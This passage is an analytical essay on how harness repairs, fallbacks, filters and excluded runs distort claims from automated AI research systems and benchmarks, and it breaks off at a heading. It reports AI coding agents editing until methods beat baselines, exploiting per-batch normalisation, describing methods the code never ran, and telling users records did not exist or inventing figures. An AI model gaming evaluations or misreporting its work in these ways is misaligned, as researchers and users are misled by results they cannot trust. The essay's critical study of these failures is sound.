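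Beel and colleagues tested one dataset, one template and one language model, so their failure rates do not describe automated research in general. The rates are also out of date. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran AI Scientist-v2 on 25 machine-learning topics with a much newer model, GPT-5.3-codex, and it failed to produce valid results on six. Their own system, working without human help, failed on two. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but crashes now seem to stop far fewer experiments.

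It is less clear that faithfulness to the stated method has improved. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Scientist-v2 on another set of topics. A physics paper the system produced claimed to use two standard particle-collision simulators, MadGraph and Pythia, but the code had fitted a simple formula to labels it generated itself.

### Editing until the result improves

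Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the paper's method. In the first stage, a coding agent writes the new method and the harness runs it. The harness labels the code non-buggy if a result file appears, and repeats the process until a version gets that label, for at most 12 iterations. A result file shows only that the program wrote some output, so this test is even weaker than the AI Scientist's check of the figures.

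In the second stage, the coding agent proposes and makes changes until the method beats the baseline, for up to 50 iterations. It is now responding to low scores rather than crashes. Fixing a crash does not by itself favour the new method, because a crash gives no information about which method is better. Editing in response to the score does favour it, because the loop stops early only if the new method wins. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the successful changes may have worked by chance.

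Some of the gains during development were also invalid. One of the published methods detects images that belong to none of a set of known classes. Test code in this field conventionally feeds in images from known and unknown classes in separate batches. The coding agent wrote methods that normalised scores using statistics from each batch, which contained only one kind of image. The code ran, but the higher test score came from this separation, and in real use the two kinds of image would arrive mixed. Miyai and colleagues report that the system often arrived at solutions like this, and they expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve.

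The edits can change the method substantially, although the aim of beating the baseline stays fixed. The generated paper partly reflects these changes, because the writing agent describes the method from the final code rather than the original idea. In our invented example, such an agent might notice that the penalty was gone. But one of the three papers that Miyai and colleagues examined in detail describes a component that the code includes as an option but the experiment never used. They attribute this to the complexity that builds up over many edits.

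### Systems that can change the hypothesis

AutoResearchClaw goes further, as it can respond to a failure with a new hypothesis. When an experiment crashes, its "self-healing" executor analyses the error, writes a targeted fix and reruns the code until it works or the repair budget runs out. Three language-model agents with different roles then debate the results, and the system decides whether to proceed to writing, refine the experiment or "pivot", which returns it to hypothesis generation with the failure recorded as evidence. The published algorithm allows ten rounds of refinement per hypothesis and two passes through hypothesis generation.

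Liu and colleagues measured what repair contributes by removing one component of the system at a time and testing it on ten topics, with three attempts per topic. The full system completed a manuscript on all ten. Without self-healing, it completed six, and those were disproportionately the easier topics. The average quality of completed papers fell from 5.62 to 4.83 on a ten-point scale.

The system also has some checks on whether the code matches the idea. Before a run, it checks for conditions that are supposed to differ but have identical code, and for metric values typed directly into the script. The coding model's prompt requires that a method called Bayesian optimisation contain the parts that define it. The prompt also calls for a small pilot run to see whether the conditions give different scores. If they don't, the program adjusts the difficulty of the task before the full experiment.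 That adjustment may be sensible, but it changes the test, so readers would need to know that the reported difference appeared only after it.

These checks did not prevent a failure on topic T10, a comparison of methods for cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. The code ran, but all eight methods gave the same output, with an estimated bias of zero. AutoResearchClaw checks the numbers in a draft against a registry of measured values, and the zeros passed because the program had produced them. A second run, in which a person asked the system to check whether the methods gave different outcomes, produced a usable comparison. The registry is still valuable. When Liu and colleagues removed the verification step, five of ten papers met the acceptance score instead of three, but three of those five contained values that were not in any measurement record.

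A pivot changes the hypothesis openly within the system, and the system saves the failure as a lesson for later runs. The automatic checks on the draft cover only numbers and citations, so they would not catch a paper that presented the second hypothesis as the original one.

Ma and colleagues' system, SAGE, runs on the AutoResearchClaw harness but tries to identify the kind of failure before changing anything. A fault in the hypothesis, the experimental design or the implementation could produce the same flat learning curve. Runs that produce no measurements go straight to code repair. For other failures, a model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and a separate critic scores how serious each one is. A fixed rule then maps the top explanation to an action, so a reader of the log can see why a diagnosis led to a particular repair.

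SAGE also has a safeguard against abandoning a hypothesis because the result was weak. Another model judges whether the run produced valid data. If it judges the data valid with a confidence of at least 0.6, the harness replaces a pivot with a revision of the method. This helps prevent the system from discarding negative findings, but a true null result could still trigger further editing. On several topics, a flat metric led to repeated changes to the method or the design.

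SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 of 12 topics, compared with five for the same harness without its diagnostic step. Ma and colleagues attribute two of the simpler harness's failures to causes outside the method, and excluding those topics gives nine of ten against five of ten. SAGE pivoted on only two topics. On another, where it could obtain no measurements, it declined to write a paper, while the simpler harness wrote one with unsupported claims.

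The comparisons between systems are harder to interpret. On a subset of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Ma and colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 an overall score of 48.2 out of 100 and the AutoResearchClaw harness 24.8. Liu and colleagues had found the reverse, with 0.596 out of 1 for AutoResearchClaw and 0.419 for AI Scientist-v2. The models, judges and topics differed, and each team's own system came first in its evaluation. Comparing results with and without a single component gives better evidence about repair, because more of the set-up stays the same.

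SAGE's papers can still misdescribe the experiment. The harness checks numbers in tables against measured values and blanks out any it cannot match, but it does not check the prose. One paper named the Friedman-1 dataset when the code had used California housing data. Other papers named libraries, models or statistical tests that the code never used. Ma and colleagues call the missing check "method-provenance grounding" and treat it as an open problem. Without this check, a repair that changes the method can leave the old description in place.

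### When the claim does not follow the repair

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), which introduces the automated research system Xcientist, defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a scientific claim and the evidence or experiment that is supposed to support it. This definition helps separate harmless changes from misleading ones, because a change to the design is not drift if the claims change with it. In the invented example, removing the penalty creates drift only if the resulting paper still makes claims about the penalty.

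Under this definition, a repair can change the hypothesis as long as every later claim is updated to match. The audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* compared four systems, including AI Scientist-v2, on three research tasks. It counted confirmed mismatches separately from missing evidence. That separation is important because a system that stores little gives an auditor few mismatches to confirm. (*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses "claim drift" more broadly, for wording that grows stronger while the evidence stays the same. That can happen without any repair.)

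Even an updated claim that matches the experiment can mislead readers. If a system changes its hypothesis after seeing the results and the paper presents the new one as a prediction made in advance, the test may seem more severe than it was. One remedy is to record the original plan in a form that later steps cannot edit. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system for research on four-legged robots that does this with immutable "experiment cards". The system rejected about three quarters of its hypotheses both with and without a store of one researcher's preferences. A loop that edited every experiment until it succeeded would be unlikely to reject so many. The system used the cards in both cases, though, so the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

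### When is a repair innocent?

Human researchers also debug their code, and nobody expects a paper to list every corrected typo. Code that crashes can't test the idea. The results from AutoResearchClaw support allowing repairs, because without self-healing the system finished mainly the easier topics. Banning repairs would therefore skew published findings toward experiments that were simple to program.

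The comparison with human debugging is limited, however, because people who fix their own experiments usually know why each component is there and later write or check the paper. They can still make mistakes, but they have a chance to notice that a fix removed what they wanted to test. In an automated system, one model may patch the code, another summarise the results and a third write the paper, with no one reading the changed lines.

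A repaired script still tests the original idea if it carries out the planned experiment. Closing a bracket or correcting a file path normally meets this condition. A change to the component under test, the baseline, the data or the metric needs a closer look, even if it is only one line long. For example, if a new method runs out of memory and the repair halves its batch size, the comparison with the baseline may no longer be fair unless the baseline gets the same change. In one forecasting experiment, SAGE corrected the denominator of an error measure. Such a correction can be right, but every method in the comparison has to use it.

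A repair that alters the design can still lead to a sound finding if the paper describes the experiment that actually ran and reports when the hypothesis changed. The number of attempts matters little for that finding, since the results of a faithful script are equally good evidence whether it took one patch or four. It matters more for a claim about the model, because the strict score counts only first attempts.

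## What happens when the harness supplies a value nobody chose?

An experiment can also change without anything failing. The technology publisher O'Reilly published a practitioner's account of a language-model agent that spent a night tuning the training of a small neural network. The run followed autoresearch, a pattern from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the agent may edit only one file, `train.py`, which holds the network and its training settings. Each experiment trains the network for five minutes and yields one number, validation bits per byte, which measures how well the network predicts text outside its training data. The agent commits each edit to Git, a program that stores versions of files. If the number is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts the edit and tries something else.

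The agent ran 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. Validation loss fell by 5.9%, but experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. On reading the logs, the practitioner found that a linter, a tool that checks and tidies code, had been rewriting one line of `train.py`. Whenever the agent saved the file with a certain learning rate at 0.5, the linter changed it to 0.3 before the script ran. (A learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's weights.)

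The agent checked its work through Git diffs, which show how stored versions of a file differ. The diffs showed the 0.5 the agent had committed, but Python loaded the 0.3 on disk. Nothing crashed, and the numbers looked plausible.

The linter affected every experiment after a certain point, so ideas tested at 0.3 may have been compared with a best score obtained at 0.5. If 0.3 was the worse setting, the loop could have rejected good ideas. Anyone who runs the committed file on a machine without the linter will train at 0.5 and may get a different result.

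This is one practitioner's report of one night. It includes no rerun at 0.5, so the agent may have run out of easy improvements. The practitioner puts the loss at about four hours of computing. That is longer than the 40 experiments spent training, so the figure must include other overhead or be a rough estimate.

The proposed remedy is a file-integrity check before every experiment, which would take about three lines of code. The harness could compute a checksum (a short fingerprint of the contents) of the text the agent wrote and another of the file about to run, then stop if they differ. The first checksum has to come from the agent's own text, because one taken after the linter has run would match the altered file. The check would miss a setting that another file overrides, so it helps to log the learning rate from inside the running program as well.

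### Substitutions that developers design

The linter overwrote a valid choice by accident. Many research systems substitute values on purpose when a model's output is unusable.

*REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to speed up the code that runs neural networks. It searches a tree of possible rewrites that may make a program faster without changing what it computes. Each time the search expands the tree, the model proposes rewrites and the harness discards the invalid ones. If none are valid, the search uses its default policy, which involves no language model.

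Tang and colleagues reported that the fallback occurred in 0% of expansions for GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, 0.08% and 0.17% for two larger open models, 10.50% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.20% for DeepSeek-Distill 7B. The speed-ups listed for DeepSeek-Distill 7B therefore measure a search in which about one expansion in six used no model. The main results used GPT-4o mini, so the fallback did not affect them. These rates understate how often the harness intervened, because an expansion with several invalid proposals and one valid one doesn't count as a fallback.

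Some harnesses fill a gap with the model's own earlier answer. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) arranged 50 language-model agents in a network, usually a ring. Each agent repeatedly estimated the time of day at which an event peaked, after seeing its neighbours' latest estimates. If an agent's request still failed after retries, the harness reused the agent's previous estimate. The average share of reused estimates ranged from zero to 3.18% across conditions, but it reached 37.87% in one trial with the model Qwen, or 587 of 1,550 estimates in a trial of the standard length.

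To the other agents, a carried-forward estimate looks like a new decision to keep the same estimate. Hirota and colleagues left these estimates out when they measured the agent whose request had failed, but its neighbours had already seen and responded to them. When they put the estimates back into the analysis, no trial of the clock task changed category. As they note, this check cannot show what the agents would have answered if the requests had succeeded. The results of the trial at 37.87% describe a panel in which more than a third of the answers were repeats.

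Hirota and colleagues did not run a panel that only carried estimates forward, but their numbers are enough to work out the result. The starting estimates were spread almost evenly around the clock, in ring order. A ring that never updated would stay that way, with neighbours close together and no common answer. Their rules would label that ring "twisted", which is also their main result for all 20 panels at a higher reasoning setting.

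The fallback pushes the panels toward the headline result but is unlikely to explain that result. Fallback rates were low on average, and agents at the higher settings closed nearly half of any gap between their own estimate and their neighbours' average, as the prompt instructed. Two panels that started from shuffled estimates also ended up twisted.

Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, use several agents running on GPT-5.4 to restore electricity after an outage. One agent writes candidate plans from a list of permitted actions, a simulator tests each plan, and another agent picks one. If that agent's reply is missing or invalid, the harness takes the plan $p$ with the highest value of

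$$S_{\text{fb}}(p) = \lambda_1 L_w + \lambda_2 N_{\text{crit}} - \lambda_3 V_{\text{viol}} - \lambda_4 I_{\text{viol}}.$$

Here $L_w$ is the restored load weighted by priority, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of critical loads restored, and the last two terms penalise voltage and line-loading violations. The operator can adjust the weights $\lambda$. If the planning agent fails, the harness builds the plans itself.

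Chowdhury and Li report no invalid outputs on the largest of their three test networks, which has 118 connection points, so the scores for that network measure a system in which the agents made every decision assigned to them. They don't report a rate of invalid outputs for the two smaller networks, so readers can't tell how many decisions there came from the formula.

They also did not test the fallback alone. That test would be just as useful despite the zero rate, because a harness that always applied the formula might choose many of the same plans as the deciding agent. The agent is instructed to prefer feasible plans, more critical loads and more weighted load, which is close to what the formula rewards.

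Another comparison suggests that software without a language model does well on this task. Chowdhury and Li tested a simpler version that did all its reasoning in a single model call, and it restored less weighted load than a conventional tree search in all six settings. On the largest network with 15 steps, the single-call version scored 3.32, the tree search 4.47 and the full system 4.63. If the fallback formula performs as well as the tree search, frequent invalid replies could raise a model's score.

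### When a tool answers a different question

Substitution can also happen in software that the harness calls. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the size range written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 people. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, so it had ignored the limit. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of the service's code "vp", the service returned no one. Every response carried the standard success code.

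Their test extends this comparison to many services. For each search parameter, they make one call without it, one with a valid value and one with a malformed value. If the malformed call returns the same results as the call without the parameter, the service has dropped the filter. If the malformed call returns nothing while the valid call returns something, the service has failed without reporting an error.

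They scored 219 malformed calls to services from 27 vendors and set aside those the services interpreted correctly. Among the rest, all 111 calls produced an error when a machine-readable specification stated the constraint on a parameter, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a written description stated it. Monid, an intermediary that checks requests against the specification before forwarding them, produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore mainly shows that software can enforce only machine-readable rules.

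Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks with some of these services. One service accepts at least 18 department names, but its description gives only one example. The models used an unaccepted name in all 88 calls and got no results. After Li and colleagues listed the accepted names in the specification, this happened in none of 89 calls.

They also examined what the model told the user in 94 runs that ended with an empty result. The model tried another value in 11 of them and never recovered any data. In 41% of the 94 runs it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it gave an invented figure. Most answers included some hedging.

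An ordinary trace of such a run shows a well-formed request and a successful response, and the harness has no intervention of its own to record. If the run is part of a research project, the paper may report "no matching records" as a finding.

Repeating a query without the filter is an easy way to find filters that the service ignored, but it does not catch every query that differs from what the task asked for. One car-search service accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars, but its description listed only "used or new" as conditions. When a task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 calls and got plausible results for a broader category.

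Li and colleagues disclose their affiliation with Monid, the intermediary in their experiments. They tested only cheap, read-only services available through it, so 44 out of 61 is not an estimate for web services in general. They released an identifier for every call, which lets others check individual results.

### When another model answers

The provider can also change which model answers. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name, or alias, and can later point that name to a newer version. Two runs under the same alias may therefore test different models. Hirota and colleagues recorded the aliases they requested but not the versions behind them, and they acknowledge they cannot verify whether replacement runs used the same version as the originals.

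WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. The safeguards altered answers only when a request looked like an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations. Anthropic responded by sending such requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and making the switch visible. While the safeguards were hidden, an evaluator could not have calculated how many answers they affected, because the altered answers were not marked.

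Anthropic now documents how it reroutes requests that its recent models' safety classifiers block. In the company's apps, another model answers by default, and the user sees a notice and a label with that model's name, according to an Anthropic help page. API developers have to turn rerouting on, and each response then includes the name of the model that produced it.

An evaluator can still misattribute answers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier for requests that might help develop competing models, so rerouting could affect automated research on ordinary topics. If the first model declines partway through a streamed answer, the second continues from the partial text. The answer then comes from two models, but the stream's opening message names only the first. Later requests in that conversation can go straight to the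 second model for about an hour. Those responses name the second model but lack the marker that shows a handoff, because no model declined them. A harness that logs only the name of the requested model would credit Fable 5 with answers from Opus.

The evaluation software Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can record the requested model, the model that answered and the number of rerouted requests for each task. When requests are rerouted, the score describes the two models together. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also warns that without rerouting, a refused task typically scores zero, and the score alone does not distinguish it from a task the model attempted and failed. The refusal rate should therefore be reported with the score.

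### Is a safe fallback a problem at all?

Engineers can answer that a fallback is good design. When a hospital has lost power, a malformed reply should not stop the restoration, and Chowdhury and Li include their fallback for this kind of reason. Operators will use the system with its fallback, so a test without it would measure a system nobody intends to run.

This reply is right for a claim about the system, provided the default is safe. Some defaults are unsafe, as in the security scanners that treat a malformed answer as "no vulnerability". The reply does not support a claim about the model. Chowdhury and Li conclude that planning with language models can be more effective than conventional learned policies, and the evidence for that has to separate the models' contribution from the surrounding software's.

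Reporting how often the fallback ran and what the system scores when it uses only the fallback would settle most of this dispute. Both can be measured without removing the fallback from the deployed system. Tang and colleagues in effect published both, because they also ran their tree search without a language model. The table shows some of their results as speed-ups over unoptimised code, for layers taken from three neural networks.

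| Source of proposals | Fallback rate | Llama-3 attention, 72 samples | Llama-3 attention, 600 samples | DeepSeek-R1 expert layer, 600 samples | FLUX attention, 600 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | – | 8.11 | 9.94 | 7.24 | 5.09 |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | 17.20% | 6.68 | 11.58 | 10.44 | 5.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.50% | 6.28 | 10.52 | 9.21 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 8.38 | 11.33 | 9.45 | 5.43 |

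On the Llama-3 layer, both small models had produced slower code than the search without a model after 72 samples, but faster code after 600. DeepSeek-Distill 7B had the highest fallback rate, yet on the DeepSeek-R1 layer it beat GPT-4o mini and far exceeded the search without a model, so the fallback cannot account for its whole result there. On the FLUX layer, it scored 5.17, compared with 5.09 for the search without a model. These figures are averages over 20 repetitions with no error ranges, so a gap that small may be chance.

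The comparison shows that the small model's contribution depended on the layer and the length of the search, although the fallback rate of 17.20% alone might suggest that it contributed little. A rate of zero can make a model's contribution look larger than it is, since a model that never triggers the fallback may still do no better than the fallback would.

The comparison can also help an operator decide whether to use the agents. On average, Chowdhury and Li's system takes 26 minutes and costs about 42 cents in model use per outage scenario. If the formula alone restored as much load, an operator might prefer it.

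How the fallback performs on the cases where it runs remains in dispute. If a benchmark asks for one answer per task, the default-substitution formula gives the strict score once the harness reports how often its default was right on the tasks where it was used. Running only the fallback on every task can give a different accuracy, because the tasks that produce invalid output may be harder than the rest. In a run with many steps, subtraction can't separate the fallback's contribution from the model's, because each substituted action affects the model's later choices. In that case, a team can rerun the same tasks with a different fallback and see how much the score changes.

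## What disappears when outputs and runs are filtered out?

Filtering leaves nothing in the results for someone to question, whereas a substituted default at least leaves a value. The omission is hardest to notice when an empty result is a good one, as it is for a security scanner.

Evron lists three explanations for why a scanner that uses a language model to look for flaws in code might report none: the code is safe, the model read the flawed code and missed the flaw, or the flaw never reached the model or the report. The report usually looks the same in each case, so a reader who concludes that the code is safe, or who blames the model when a flaw surfaces later, is assuming which explanation is correct.

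### Thirteen points of loss

Evron read the source code of twelve open-source harnesses, each at a fixed version, covering every stage from choosing files to writing the report. Where a loss depended on runtime behavior, Evron ran that stage alone on a planted input, usually without a model, and checked everything the harness delivers to its users. The evidence for the other losses is the source code. The table sorts the 13 points by where they act.

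| Where | Point of loss | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model or alongside it | Unrecognised file types | Files whose extension is not on the harness's list |
| | Argument count mismatch | Code reached through calls that leave out optional arguments |
| | Built-in name conflict | Functions that share a name with one built into the language |
| | Unrecognised entry points | Code that a framework starts, such as a background task |
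| | Scan limits | Whatever lies past a fixed number of files or functions |
| | Suppression comments | Warnings on lines that carry an "ignore this" marker |
| | Inactive rules | Flaws that only an unused check would find |
| | Keyword skipping | Files such as `auth/login.py`, because the path contains "log" |
| | Unparsed code | Code inside macros, or code that the build does not compile |
| | Blind spots in change-only scans | Deleted safety checks, and unchanged files that an edit elsewhere makes unsafe |
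| After the model | Verification filtering | Findings that a later check rejects or cannot read |
| In storage | Overridden findings | A flaw that returns after someone marked it "fixed" |
| | Stale caching | Flaws that a fresh scan would find but a stored result does not show |

A better model would not recover what the first ten stages remove, because the model either never receives it or has no part in that check. Scan limits can also stop an analysis partway through. In the scanner OpenAnt, conventional code removes 96.4% of functions before any model runs. This step is meant to skip code that outside input cannot reach, but a function removed by mistake is not examined again.

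### File types, replies and caches

OpenAnt identifies a file's language only by its extension and ignores files without a recognised one. It therefore never parses an executable script called `bin/deploy`, although Linux runs scripts according to their first line and permissions, whatever their name. If the file is renamed to end in `.py`, OpenAnt scans it.

Evron also ran the file-selection code of six harnesses on one flawed Python file. All six dropped the file before its code reached their model, five of them without notice. Four dropped it because its name had no extension. Visa's scanner skipped it because it was in a folder of tests, and recorded the exclusion in its report. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review removed the file's contents because a comment included "@generated", a marker for machine-written code. When Evron put the same flaw in an ordinary file, all six selected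 that file.

The planted file combined several features that harnesses skip, so six out of six is not a typical rate. Anthropic's harness still listed the file's name in the prompt, so a model with tools for opening files might have found the code. Evron did not run the models. The test still shows that a count of skipped items can be too low. OpenAnt normally reports how many test files it skipped, but it checks file extensions first, so it left this file out of the count.

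The three harnesses that count an unreadable reply as "no vulnerability" each expect a different format. Rivian's ai-sast accepts a flaw as real only if the reply begins with "TRUE", so it rejects a flaw if the reply begins "Verdict: TRUE". iris turns any reply it cannot parse as JSON into an empty result, and RepoAudit needs an "Answer:" line it can match.

A high accuracy score can hide a default that counts unreadable replies as "no flaw", because the default is correct for every function without a flaw. If 10 of 100 functions have a flaw and the harness cannot read any of the replies, the scanner still scores 90% accuracy while finding none of the flaws.

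A harness can also discard a reply it parsed correctly. The harness raptor, which Evron also helps maintain, downgrades a finding and leaves it out of the results file if no other tool or project rule supports it. It would have reported the same code if the model had merely called it "suspicious". Evron confirmed this behaviour in six complete runs with GPT-6 Astra.

Caches cause a different kind of loss. To save money, raptor stores the model's verdicts and reuses them for identical requests. Each request includes the code, so editing the code normally triggers a new analysis. But the comparison doesn't include the harness's version, and stored verdicts never expire by default. If an update changes how the harness works but not the prompt, unchanged code keeps its old "clean" verdict.

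Capital One's VulnHunter has a cruder version of the problem. Its resume option skips any repository that already has a results file, even if the code has changed since. When Evron ran the option on such a repository, it scanned nothing. Anyone repeating a scan to check an earlier result should clear these stores first, because otherwise the second result may just be a copy of the first.

Evron chose the twelve harnesses as illustrations and did not measure how often the losses occur in real code. Six of the 13 points rest on a silent loss in just one harness. The study therefore doesn't show what share of clean reports are wrong. It does support recording errors, timeouts and unreadable replies as "not analysed" instead of "clean". The same distinction would help in automated research, where "we found no effect" and "the test never finished" can both end up as an empty row. Evron expects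 the reliability findings to apply outside security but tested only security tools.

### Runs removed from the denominator

Scanner filters remove findings. Studies of agents more often remove whole runs, which shrinks the number by which the score is divided.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five agent frameworks generate research ideas with five language models, starting each run from five published papers. They counted a run as valid if it finished and produced a non-empty idea in a format their software could read. Of 232,800 runs, 219,655 (94.4%) were valid.

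Tang and Yang list the number of runs for each model and framework but give only one overall total of valid ideas, so readers cannot tell whether validity differed between models or frameworks. There are reasons to expect a difference. The simplest framework made a single model call, while Agent Laboratory had two simulated researchers discuss a plan for up to eight turns, and the run counted only if one of them issued the plan as a correctly formatted command. The models also ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, and small models tend to produce more invalid output. In the extreme case, all 13,145 missing runs could belong to one framework, which would then have lost 28% of its runs.

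A study's main conclusion can still hold when some runs are missing. Tang and Yang found that AI-generated ideas are less varied than human papers in the same research area. They measured variety as the average distance between pairs of texts, where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means no similarity. The ideas averaged 0.554 and the papers 0.599. If the missing runs were spread evenly, about 11% of pairs would include a missing idea. Those pairs would need to average 0.96 to raise the ideas' overall average to 0.599, which is hardly plausible for ideas that start from the same area.

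Comparisons between frameworks are less certain. Agent Laboratory's ideas had an average distance of 0.541, compared with 0.570 for ResearchAgent. If all the missing runs came from Agent Laboratory, the pairs with a missing idea would need an average distance of only 0.60 to make the two frameworks equal, and human papers already reach that. Strict scoring can't resolve this, because an idea that no model produced has no distance from anything. A validity rate for each framework and model would show how uncertain the comparisons are.

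*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of detail. In each of its 25 data-analysis tasks, an agent follows instructions from a simulated user and submits a file of predictions. The agent succeeds if its predictions score at least as well as those from a human analyst's notebook. The models are old, so the numbers are useful only as an example of reporting.

| Model | Valid submissions | Success, all runs | Success, valid submissions only |
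|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 45.45% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 41.67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 40.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 25.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 17.65% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | 4% | 33.33% |

o3 has the lowest success rate over all runs, a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's, but it ranks above both DeepSeek models when only valid submissions are counted. The percentages correspond to one success in three valid submissions for o3 and six in 24 for DeepSeek-V3, so o3's 33.33% is a very weak estimate. Filtering also separates the three leading models, which each succeeded on ten tasks. Claude falls to third among them only because it submitted a valid file in every run.

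In this benchmark, most invalid submissions should count as failures. Some agents described analyses they had never run, and o3 averaged about one piece of code per run. Others misspelled column names or gave probabilities where the task asked for yes or no. A few causes are harder to attribute to the model alone, because the harness stopped any piece of code after 200 seconds and any conversation after 30 rounds. Gemini sometimes ran out of rounds because it kept asking the user for confirmation. Li and colleagues report the causes as well as the rates, so readers can decide which failures to attribute to the model.

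### Tasks that would not run

Laboratories sometimes leave out tasks because their own computers cannot run them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which omits 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. A footnote names all 23, and OpenAI adds that the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures.

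OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the same 23 omissions but leaves out the more conservative score, which readers can calculate. GPT-5's 74.9% becomes 71.5% if all 23 tasks count as failures and 76.1% if they all count as solved. The same calculation for the older model o3, which scored 69.1%, gives a range from 65.9% to 70.5%, so GPT-5 stays ahead whatever happened on the missing tasks.

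Results from different organisations are harder to compare when they leave out different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or because software versions conflict. It also reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Whether a task can be run evidently depends on who is running it. Others can correct for these differences if an organisation states how many tasks it left out and names them, but not if it doesn't disclose that it used a subset.

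### Exclusions chosen before and after the results

The timing of an exclusion affects how far readers can trust it. OpenAI published its list of 23 excluded tasks with GPT-4.1, months before it released GPT-5, so it did not choose them by looking at GPT-5's reported failures. The list could still favour GPT-5 by chance. OpenAI does not state whether it made the list before it had GPT-4.1's results.

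Some exclusions have to come after the runs, because only the results reveal the problem. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, dropped eight tasks in version 4.0. Two had become too easy, two prompted refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The maintainers called a task too easy if all the latest models they considered solved it five times out of five.

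Dropping a task that every model always solves lowers all the scores but doesn't change the models' ranking, while dropping one that only some models refuse helps those models. The maintainers limit the harm by giving the new task set its own version number and requiring new runs, so nobody should compare a 4.0 score directly with an older one.

The riskiest approach is to look for faults only where a model failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Those tasks are a sensible place to look for tests that reject correct answers, but tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be found among the successes. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, and auditors remove 80 faulty tasks from among its failures. The score rises to 83%, although the model has solved no additional tasks. The removals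 may all be justified, but the new score would not be reliable until the auditors had examined the successes just as closely. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark instead of publishing a score on the remaining tasks.

### When does a crash say nothing about the model?

If a server loses power halfway through a run, evaluators have a good reason to exclude that run, because the power loss isn't evidence that the model would have failed.

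This defence needs the crash to be unrelated to what the model was doing. Let $Y$ mean that the agent would solve the task in an undisturbed run, and $C$ that the run finishes without a crash. The score on finished runs equals the score on all runs only if

$$P(Y \mid C) = P(Y).$$

Long runs can break this condition even when crashes are random. Suppose servers crash at an average rate of 0.1 per hour, so a one-hour run has a 90% chance of finishing and an eight-hour run has a 45% chance. Half the tasks take one hour and half take eight, and the model can solve 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. Its true success rate is 55%, but its rate among finished runs is 63%, because crashes remove more of the long tasks, which it solves less often. At a more realistic rate of 0.02 crashes per hour, excluding crashed runs raises the score by less than two percentage points.

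Models also put different loads on the system. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It sometimes hit time and output limits. Terminal-Bench's maintainers note that they had not enabled a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. Those failures came from both the model's behaviour and the harness's settings, so excluding them as technical errors would have favoured the model that used the most tokens.

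Preventing such failures is better than deciding afterwards how to count them. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected the tasks to need, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

Rerunning the crashed tasks also helps, because it puts the hard tasks back into the average. Some bias can remain, since an agent may take a short or a long route through the same task, and long attempts still crash more often. If the crash rate $h$ is constant and does not depend on the agent, an evaluator can correct for this by giving each finished run of $t$ hours a weight of $e^{ht}$, which brings the 63% in the example back to 55%. If the agent caused the crash, for instance by filling the machine's memory, the correction does not work, and the run belongs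 in the denominator as a failure.

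## What do retries and selection do to a claim of autonomous discovery?

Claiming that a system made a discovery by itself means claiming that it chose the idea, decided which run to trust and recognised which result was worth reporting, as well as writing the paper. If people did part of that work, or if the system succeeded only after many attempts, the claim has to be narrower, even if nobody edited the text.

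### From 161 ideas to three papers

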